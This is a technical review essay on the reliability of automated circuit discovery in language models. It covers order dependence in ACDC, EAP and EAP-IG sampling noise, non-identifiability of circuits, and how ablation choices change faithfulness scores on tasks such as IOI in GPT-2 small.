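Ablating one part of a clean run at a time misses both inputs of an OR gate, and restoring one part of a corrupted run at a time misses both inputs of an AND gate, as Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out. Greedy search does slightly better because it leaves earlier ablations in place while testing the next edge. Once it has ablated one input of an OR gate, the remaining input becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer built to contain an OR gate fed by two heads. ACDC deleted the head it visited first and kept the other.

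| Gate | Greedy search that ablates a clean run | Greedy search that restores a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | keeps every input | keeps only the last input visited |
| OR | keeps only the last input visited | keeps every input |
| ADDER | keeps every input | keeps every input |

ACDC ablates edges in clean runs, so it can miss edges of OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates and any one edge of each OR gate. If the gates are independent, the number of equally small circuits is the product of the numbers of inputs to the OR gates. For example, ten OR gates with two inputs each give 1,024 circuits.

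To address this, they run both searches. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if only the ablating search keeps it, an OR gate if only the restoring search does, and an ADDER gate if both do. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the supposed gates behaved as expected. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate also came almost exclusively from components with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while those to an AND gate typically came from components with different roles. These results are good evidence that many of the edges ACDC chooses between are interchangeable.

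The combined search also gave more consistent circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For ACDC circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI, the combined search lowered the average count by about 22. They attribute ACDC's randomness to its search order. The published figure is a difference between two averages, so we can't tell from it what share of the disagreement the combined search removed.

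The remedy cannot remove all of the order dependence, because some structures are neither AND gates nor OR gates. When any two of the six edges suffice, the ablating search keeps the last two it visits. The restoring search begins with every edge corrupted. It visits a first, and restoring a has no effect because one clean edge is not enough, so the search discards a and leaves it restored. Restoring any one of the other edges then makes the node work, so the search keeps all five. In general, when any r of k edges suffice, the restoring search keeps the last k − r + 1 edges it visits. The combined circuit contains every edge except the first one visited, so there are still six possible results.

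ADDER gates can also make the result depend on order, despite the last row of the table. When the changes in the logits are small, KL divergence grows roughly with their square. Suppose ten edges contribute equally and deleting n of them produces a divergence of 0.01n². Successive deletions then add 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. With τ = 0.06, ACDC deletes the first three edges it visits and keeps the other seven, so different orders can produce 120 different circuits. No edge here is a substitute for another, so a circuit that changes with the order does not prove that the model has redundant parts.

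### Shuffling the heads of GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order directly in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI with the heads of each layer in a different order, keeping the layers in their usual sequence and τ at 0.00398. In most of the paper they deliberately search for circuits that share as few edges as possible, but they did not do so in this experiment.

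| | Resampling ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edges found in every run | 174 | 302 |
| Edges found in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |
| Average edges per circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
| Average accuracy | 90.75% | 87.5% |

With resampling, about half of an average circuit appeared in every run, and the other half depended on how the experimenters had numbered the heads. With zero ablation, only about 14 per cent of an average circuit appeared in every run. Larger circuits should overlap more by chance, and the zero-ablation circuits are six times as large, so their size does not explain the lower agreement.

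The 174 edges common to all runs are 29 per cent of the 608 found in any run. Any two circuits must overlap by at least that much, and probably by more, because each new run can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second. The overlap is also far too large to be a coincidence, since two random sets of 353 edges from a graph of this size would share about four. So ACDC does find a stable set of edges on IOI, but that set need not work by itself, and in the six-edge example it is empty.

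The experiment does not show why the remaining edges change. Some are presumably inputs to OR gates, but at such a low threshold many others may be weak edges whose effect falls just above or just below τ, depending on what the search has already deleted. The average circuit also fails on about one prompt in eleven, since its accuracy is 90.75 per cent on prompts that GPT-2 small always answers correctly. The test does show that the order in which edges are visited, which makes no difference to the model's computation, has a large effect on the published graph. This order is easy to overlook. Chen, Jin and colleagues give increasing head number as ACDC's default, whereas Conmy and colleagues report using decreasing order in most of their experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues also obtained different circuits from repeated ACDC runs on Pythia models, and they too attribute this to greedy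 pruning having to choose among redundant edges.

### Why not look for the smallest circuit?

The smallest faithful circuit is a target that does not depend on visiting order, but greedy search can return a much larger circuit. Suppose that a model has four components, a, b, c and d, and that its output requires at least one component from each of the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. Component a is enough by itself. But if the search visits a first, it deletes a, because b, c and d together still meet every requirement. None of those three can then be removed, so the search returns {b, c, d}, which is three times the size of {a}. With a hundred requirements of this form, the returned circuit would be a hundred times the size of {a}.

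The minimum hitting set problem is to pick the fewest components that meet every requirement. Any instance of it can be written as a network with an OR gate for each requirement and one AND gate to combine them, so a method that always found the smallest circuit would also solve every hitting set problem. That problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

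In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study such questions systematically because they are concerned that researchers rely on heuristics for problems whose difficulty nobody has established. They use parameterised complexity theory, among other tools, to examine whether a hard problem becomes manageable when some quantity, such as the size of the circuit, stays small. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, a related talk about explaining cognition through its neural implementation, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue that the task would remain computationally hard even if every practical obstacle disappeared. They also prove that it is inapproximable, so accepting a nearly correct answer does not avoid the difficulty.

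Weaker goals are much cheaper, as the number of faithfulness tests shows:

| Goal | Order of growth for n edges | For 32,923 edges |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit with at least one edge it cannot lose | log n | about 15 |
| A circuit that cannot lose any single edge | n² | about 1.1 billion |
| The smallest circuit, by checking all edge sets | 2ⁿ | a number with 9,911 digits |

The first row uses a binary search that Adolfi and colleagues devised. The second requires repeating greedy passes until one deletes nothing. ACDC makes only one pass, so it doesn't guarantee even the second row's property, because an edge that mattered when ACDC tested it may have become useless after later deletions.

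A circuit that cannot lose any single edge may still be able to lose several together, as in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues. For example, it may be able to lose the edges of two heads whose effects on the logits cancel out. Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality do not exclude such cases. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can meet all three criteria and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them.

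### Does a proof of minimality make the circuit unique?

Hadad and colleagues identify a condition, monotonicity, under which one greedy pass returns a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit. Monotonicity means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the search keeps an edge because deleting it would break the current circuit, then under monotonicity no smaller circuit inside the current one can be faithful without that edge, so the search doesn't need to test it again. Heads that lower the correct answer's logit violate this condition under ordinary tests, because adding one can push a faithful circuit outside the test's tolerance.

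Their verified tests of inputs and of replacement values satisfy the condition if a circuit has to pass both and the replacement values come from a region at least as large as that of the inputs. Adding a component to the circuit means giving it its true value, which the test has already covered. The proof also requires that mixing values from different inputs always gives a state the network can reach.

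Under a monotone test, they can also look for the smallest circuit. They search for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection with at least one component from each blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. The algorithm lists small blocking sets first and solves the resulting hitting set problem, which modern solvers can often manage even though it is hard in the worst case. The size of the solution is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the solution also passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest faithful circuit.

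Hadad and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly as small as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. On MNIST digits, a greedy search that verified robustness to input changes took about 612 seconds per circuit, compared with 0.3 seconds for the usual sampling method. All of the verified circuits were robust over the whole region of input changes, compared with only 19 per cent of those found by sampling. The verified circuits were also larger, with about 16 neurons on average instead of 13. Current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

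None of these guarantees implies that the circuit is unique. In the example with six edges, every group of five is a blocking set, because removing it leaves only one edge. No single edge belongs to all of these groups, but every group contains at least one edge from any given pair. The algorithm would correctly report that the smallest circuit has two edges, and all 15 possible pairs would fit that description.

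If the test is monotone, uniqueness is simple to check. The check deletes each edge on its own from the full model and collects the edges whose deletion breaks the task. Every faithful circuit must contain all of these edges. If they are sufficient by themselves, they form the only faithful circuit from which no edge can be removed. Otherwise, there are at least two such circuits, because each must include an edge outside this set, and some faithful circuit avoids that edge. For GPT-2 small, this takes 32,924 tests, one for each edge and one for the collected set.

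IOI would almost certainly fail this check. The backup heads can replace all three name movers, so no edge from a name mover is indispensable unless the tolerance is very tight. The backup heads are presumably also dispensable one at a time. A circuit made only of indispensable edges would then have no head to copy the name to the output.

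## How much does the circuit change with the sample, the random seed and the method?

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge of the intact model at once, so the order of the edges doesn't affect the scores, as it does in ACDC. The scores still depend on the prompts and on how the researcher computes them. Mask learning doesn't depend on edge order either, but its training involves random choices.

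### How EAP and EAP-IG score an edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the patching of each edge with a first-order estimate. For an edge from node u to node v,

score(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · ∇_v L(x)

Here z_u and z_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt. The last factor is the gradient of the loss L, usually the negated task metric, with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt x. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges on a pair of prompts. EAP then averages the absolute scores over many pairs and keeps the k edges with the highest averages.

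The estimates can be poor. On a task in which a small model completes Python docstrings, they accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true patching effects. One cause is a zero gradient. Suppose the metric rises one for one with an activation up to 1 and is constant beyond that. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero. With KL divergence as the metric, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum before any patching and its gradient there is zero.

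Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings, x and x′:

score(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

They use m = 5. If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.4, and EAP-IG estimates a drop of 0.8. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the true patching effects, and EAP's correlation was always lower. EAP-IG generally ranked edges better than EAP only among the top 50 or so.

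### Why a cut-off magnifies small changes

An edge's effect varies a lot between prompts, even when it is computed exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

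Under a top-k rule, this variation can produce different circuits. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place, with true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each edge's score has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the scores vary independently and the sample has 100 prompts, the weaker edge is chosen about 36 per cent of the time. With exact effects, whose standard deviation is half the mean, it would still be chosen about 23 per cent of the time.

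Such near-ties become more common as k grows. On IOI, Syed and colleagues found only six edges outside the reference circuit with scores beyond ±0.25, so most edges have small scores and a large k puts the cut-off among them. This may explain a result from Chen, Jin and colleagues, who ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The resulting circuits differed, and their average overlap fell as k increased. They regard this as evidence against a single privileged mechanism, but sampling noise among the weak edges would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not rule it out.

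Changing one edge can also remove many others. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues delete every node that has lost all its inputs or all its outputs. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, this step left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential on this task.

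### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux and colleagues measured how much this instability affects finished circuits. They used IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and must give an ending above 41. For each task and model, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each.

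| Task | Model | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |

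Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their edges. An index of 0.67 therefore means that they share about 80 per cent of their edges, and 0.33 means about half. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the agreement task in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, and there the method typically returns a single edge.

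Four of the eight rows have little bearing on identifiability. On IOI and agreement, the Llama circuits disagree with the model on at least about two-thirds of the prompts, so they would fail any reasonable test of faithfulness. Their variation shows that EAP-IG is unreliable at these settings, not that the model has many good circuits.

Circuits overlapped by 0.79 on average across newly generated datasets and by 0.80 across paraphrased prompts, compared with 0.56 across bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. But a fresh sample should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The error on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with the new datasets, so the runs may have differed in more than how the data were sampled.

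They also varied the method's settings on the same data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, three variants returned the same 20 edges. Another variant, which blends internal activations instead of input embeddings, returned five edges, only one of which was among the 20. The error was 0.11 for the 20-edge circuit and 0.10 for the five-edge one. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, circuits of 28 and 10 edges shared three edges and had errors of 0.19 and 0.20. These comparisons are stronger evidence of non-identifiability than the bootstrap, because the circuits differ greatly but have nearly the same error.

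Even so, the same edges tend to recur. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, with several settings varied at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. Seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. One of the seven runs from head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit, to the output.

### Random seeds and the training target

Edge Pruning is a form of mask learning in which switched-off edges take their values from a corrupted prompt. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with different random seeds and two training targets. One target is a cross-entropy loss on the task's answer. The other, Edge Pruning's original target, is the KL divergence from the full model's distribution over all tokens.

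| Task | Training target | Lowest overlap between seeds | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

If both circuits have the average size of 320 edges, an overlap of 0.064 means they share about 38 edges. Two random sets of 320 edges would share about three. With the full distribution as the target, even the least similar pair shares about half its edges.

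A stricter target leaves fewer acceptable circuits. A circuit can answer an IOI prompt correctly by ranking the right name above its competitors, but to match the full distribution it must also reproduce the probabilities of "the", "her" and some 50,000 other tokens. Edges that made no difference to the name can then become necessary, so it is unsurprising that the circuits are larger and more alike.

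The greater agreement does not make these circuits better accounts of the task. They are larger but less accurate, by more than 11 percentage points on docstrings. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that the additional stability comes from edges that preserve the model's overall output, not from computation specific to the task. Researchers studying how the model picks the name may therefore get a more reproducible circuit by including many edges unrelated to that choice.

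### Circuits that recur for every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, May 2026) shows how common such machinery is. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in the circuits for at least half of its examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons.

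Two measurements summarise the results. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

| EAP-IG circuits made of | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

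The larger components recur from example to example, but ablating their circuit for addition damaged indirect object identification (IOI) about as much as ablating their circuit for IOI did. The neurons seldom recur but are specific to their task, except in IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

The high consistency partly reflects the small number of large components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of them, including 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit for one example has about 23 nodes. In the Gemma models, over 93 per cent of the task circuits' nodes were MLP blocks. Such a circuit is nearly a list of the model's MLP blocks, which would look much the same for any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token.

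Some components seem to be specific to one task. Ablating the nodes that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. No other task showed such a clear separation. A stable circuit of heads and MLP blocks is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism specific to one task.

### Different prompts, different circuits

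Averaging over prompts assumes that the model treats them all alike. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails by mixing addition problems with entity binding, in which the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

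The mixed circuit was largely a union of the two single-task circuits. About 28 per cent of its edges belonged to both, 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, and 2 per cent to neither. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore does not show that the dataset involves only one mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then wrote variants of four familiar tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a circuit as failing on the other variant only if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score of a circuit discovered on questions about the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on questions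 about the eighth.

They interpret the failures as evidence of different mechanisms within one task. Non-identifiability makes this interpretation less certain, because another equally faithful circuit for the first variant might have worked on the second. They propose clustering examples by edge scores and finding a circuit for each cluster, and they treat the clusters as hypotheses about the mechanisms.

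*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt individually, without patching. Its method, ACC++, breaks the calculation behind a head's attention into separate directions. It then looks for the signals from earlier components, along those directions, that the head needs to attend where it does. It repeats the search for each earlier head, working back from the output. The resulting circuit describes what causes the attention, so it is not quite the same as an EAP circuit.

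They compared these circuits by Jaccard distance and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 small, IOI prompts fell into two families, depending on whether the indirect object was the first name ("Mary and John … John gave") or the second ("John and Mary … John gave"). Pythia-160M had more families, which were smaller and followed the wording of the sentence.

Both families in GPT-2 small use head 9.9 to copy the name, but the signals that guide it differ. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object comes first, this label cannot apply, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about the sentence's structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the separation into families does not depend on them. If this separation is right, a circuit found from mixed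 IOI prompts combines two routes to the same head, and the proportions of the mixture affect which edges the circuit includes.

### Different methods on the same task

Researchers first judged automated methods by how well they recovered the components of circuits found by hand. EAP did well on this test, but Hanna and colleagues showed in 2024 that its circuits could still be unfaithful, because a circuit can contain most of the right components and lack one edge that the rest depend on.

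They found the same problem when they compared tasks. The circuits for naming the country of a given capital and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks. Across all pairs, overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly (0.86 for nodes), but mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks.

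The choice of method can change the circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activation by a modified gradient. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the direction of the patch, since their version of RelP takes its gradients on the corrupted prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages them over the path between the clean and corrupted prompts.

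### What would more data remove?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability. Their bootstrap results could reflect sampling noise, non-identifiability or both. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes clustered around several values. The method could have been switching between a few distinct circuits, but a handful of borderline edges could produce the same clusters.

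More prompts would resolve many near-ties between edges. In the earlier example, raising the sample from 100 prompts to 10,000 cuts the chance of choosing the weaker edge from 36 per cent to about one in 7,000. If the two edges have exactly the same average score, each is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the sample size.

Other differences would persist for reasons unrelated to redundancy. With enough prompts, EAP would return a stable circuit, but that circuit could still be wrong because EAP's approximation errors would remain. A large sample of IOI prompts would also give a stable average over the two name orders, but that average would still depend on the proportion of each in the sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits also change with how common the prompts' tokens are.

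The Edge Pruning results are the best evidence here of real non-identifiability. With the same task and training target, different seeds produce circuits that share few edges but answer almost every IOI prompt correctly. Chance determines which circuit the training finds, but this does not weaken the evidence, because both circuits pass the test. However, accuracy is a lenient test, and the comparison of seeds did not test completeness. Hanna and colleagues expected a circuit that was both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique".

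## How far does a faithfulness score depend on the way the rest of the model is switched off?

A faithfulness test has no neutral way to switch off the parts of the model outside the circuit, because later components always receive some value in place of those parts' outputs. Miller and colleagues divide the test into six choices, and the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0 to above 100 per cent depending on how they made them.

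### The six choices

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers; attention heads and MLP blocks; the separate inputs of each head; neurons |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | Treat a component alike at every position, or keep it only at the positions the circuit specifies |
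| Direction | Put corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit or on its complement |

Paths are the most specific kind of component. If head A affects the output both directly and through head B, a tester can ablate the route through B and leave the direct route intact. But a model has too many paths to test them all. Even if each attention layer of GPT-2 small counted as a single node, the model would have about 16.8 million (2^24) paths from input to output.

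Direction and set combine into four different tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result expected of a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The model can no longer do the task |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model can do the task again |
| Clean | Corrupt the complement | The model can still do the task |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The model still cannot do the task |

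The middle two tests both measure whether the circuit is enough, but they can give different results. Restoring a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run also sends clean information along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies, including the IOI and ACDC papers, and no two had made the same six choices. The studies' faithfulness scores are therefore not directly comparable.

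### What the replacement value keeps

An activation usually has a part that is the same on every prompt of a task and a part that varies. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the constant part. Resampling replaces the activation with one from another prompt, so it keeps whatever the two prompts have in common and adds details from the other prompt.

On IOI, replacement values from similar sentences preserve the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to include the components that produce this signal. Zeros can also put the network into a state it never reaches on real text, so some of the drop in performance may not come from the missing information.

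*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows how much this can matter. In its first study, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities, labelled A and B, for each of ten countries. The study selected the 12 MLP neurons that, when zeroed, most reduced the margin between the logits of the right and wrong letters. Zeroing all 12 reduced the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the margin by 24 per cent.

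Replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions (resampling) had almost no effect, even when the other question had a different correct letter. Mean ablation had no effect either, because the activations were nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing changed them about twenty times as much as resampling did. The model needs this constant signal to answer well, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about the particular country. In the paper's second study, however, which used questions that require two facts, another set of neurons was about as sensitive to resampling as to zeroing.

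Resampling has the opposite problem, because it can insert a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model gave an accuracy of about 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling the entire model gave 0 per cent, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0 per cent under resampling. The original researchers were trying to locate where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit, so this score does not refute their claim, but it does show that a low score can come from information the test inserted.

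### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating nodes, keeping each head only at its specified token positions. They replaced the ablated activations with their means over prompts that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". With this set-up, the circuit scored 87 per cent.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100 per cent, so on a typical prompt the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. They consider this result concerning because this version of the test most closely matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who describe the circuit by its edges and positions.

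Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when the test no longer distinguished between token positions. Some combinations of choices gave negative scores, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Miller and colleagues point out that, with such scores, Wang's team would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different edges.

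The score also depended on the prompts. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template, and an average over so few presumably retains traces of their particular names. The circuit also scored higher when the indirect object was the second name in the opening clause ("BABA" order) than when it was the first ("ABBA"). Franco and colleagues' circuits for individual prompts also split by name order, which may mean that the 2022 circuit describes one of the two routes better than the other.

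### Two ways to average

Even with the ablation fixed, the faithfulness score depends on how the tester combines results from different prompts. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average logit difference. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave much higher scores on IOI.

The choice can even reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose there are two prompts, and the model is confident about only one of them:

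| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Ratio of the means | Mean of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 5.0 | 0.5 | | |
| Circuit A | 4.5 (90%) | 0.1 (20%) | 84% | 55% |
| Circuit B | 2.5 (50%) | 0.6 (120%) | 56% | 85% |

The ratio of the means gives most weight to prompts on which the model has a large logit difference, so circuit A scores higher, while the mean of the ratios weights all prompts equally, so circuit B scores higher. The mean of the ratios is also unstable when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent on IOI.

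Both averages hide variation between prompts. A circuit that recovers nothing on half the prompts and 200 per cent on the other half can average a perfect 100 per cent. On IOI, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

### A compiled model with a known circuit

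In a trained model, nobody knows which score is right. The compiler Tracr avoids this problem by turning a short piece of code into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One Tracr model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

Only one MLP block and one attention head in this model contribute to its output. The head receives one edge from the MLP block and another directly from the input. It uses the input edge only to get the position of each character.

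Whether the input edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Resampling replaces the input with another string, but the third character is still in third position, so the head receives the same position information and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the position information and the model fails, so the edge looks essential. Full knowledge of the weights does not resolve the disagreement, because it depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

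This affected an earlier comparison of circuit-discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but all three methods they compared used resampling or an approximation to it, so the methods appeared to miss real edges. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer and adapted the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a second Tracr model, which reverses a sequence.

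### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

Many researchers find a circuit made of edges but test it at the level of nodes, leaving a component's entire output intact if at least one of its outgoing edges belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

The difference can be very large. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP block. A head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, one to each head and MLP block in the later layers and one to the output. If ACDC selects one of these edges, a source-level test keeps all 392.

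Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on a copying task, using the edges that ACDC had selected for every kind of input they tried. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12 per cent when they kept only these shared edges and about 97 per cent when they kept every edge from the same nodes. The complete ACDC circuits reached 88 per cent at edge level. Keeping the extra edges from the shared nodes raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in this model and by 22 in Pythia-70M, the smallest of the five they tested.

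A source-level test can give different circuits the same score just because they contain the same nodes. The score also reflects information that travels along edges the researcher has declared unnecessary.

The stricter test gave a lower score here but a higher one on IOI, probably because the metrics differ. The IOI score is based on the logit difference, and removing more edges can remove influences that favour the wrong name and so raise the logit difference above the full model's.

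In the same experiments, the results depended on the replacement value. When the edges found for only one kind of input were added to the shared core of Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy rose by 76 percentage points under resampling, 14 under mean ablation and less than 1 under zero ablation. ACDC had selected the edges by resampling, and in the three largest models the resulting circuits hardly worked under zero ablation.

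### Is there a best replacement value?

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that ablation should measure the best performance the model could achieve without a component's information. A replacement value can hurt performance in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later components need, and only this harm reflects the component's importance. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or reaches an incoherent state.

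Their method, optimal ablation, replaces component A with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E_x [ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is its output when A is set to a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs, for example as a KL divergence. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a lower expected loss than the best constant, because drawing a at random gives an expected loss that averages the losses for different constants, and an average is never lower than its smallest term.

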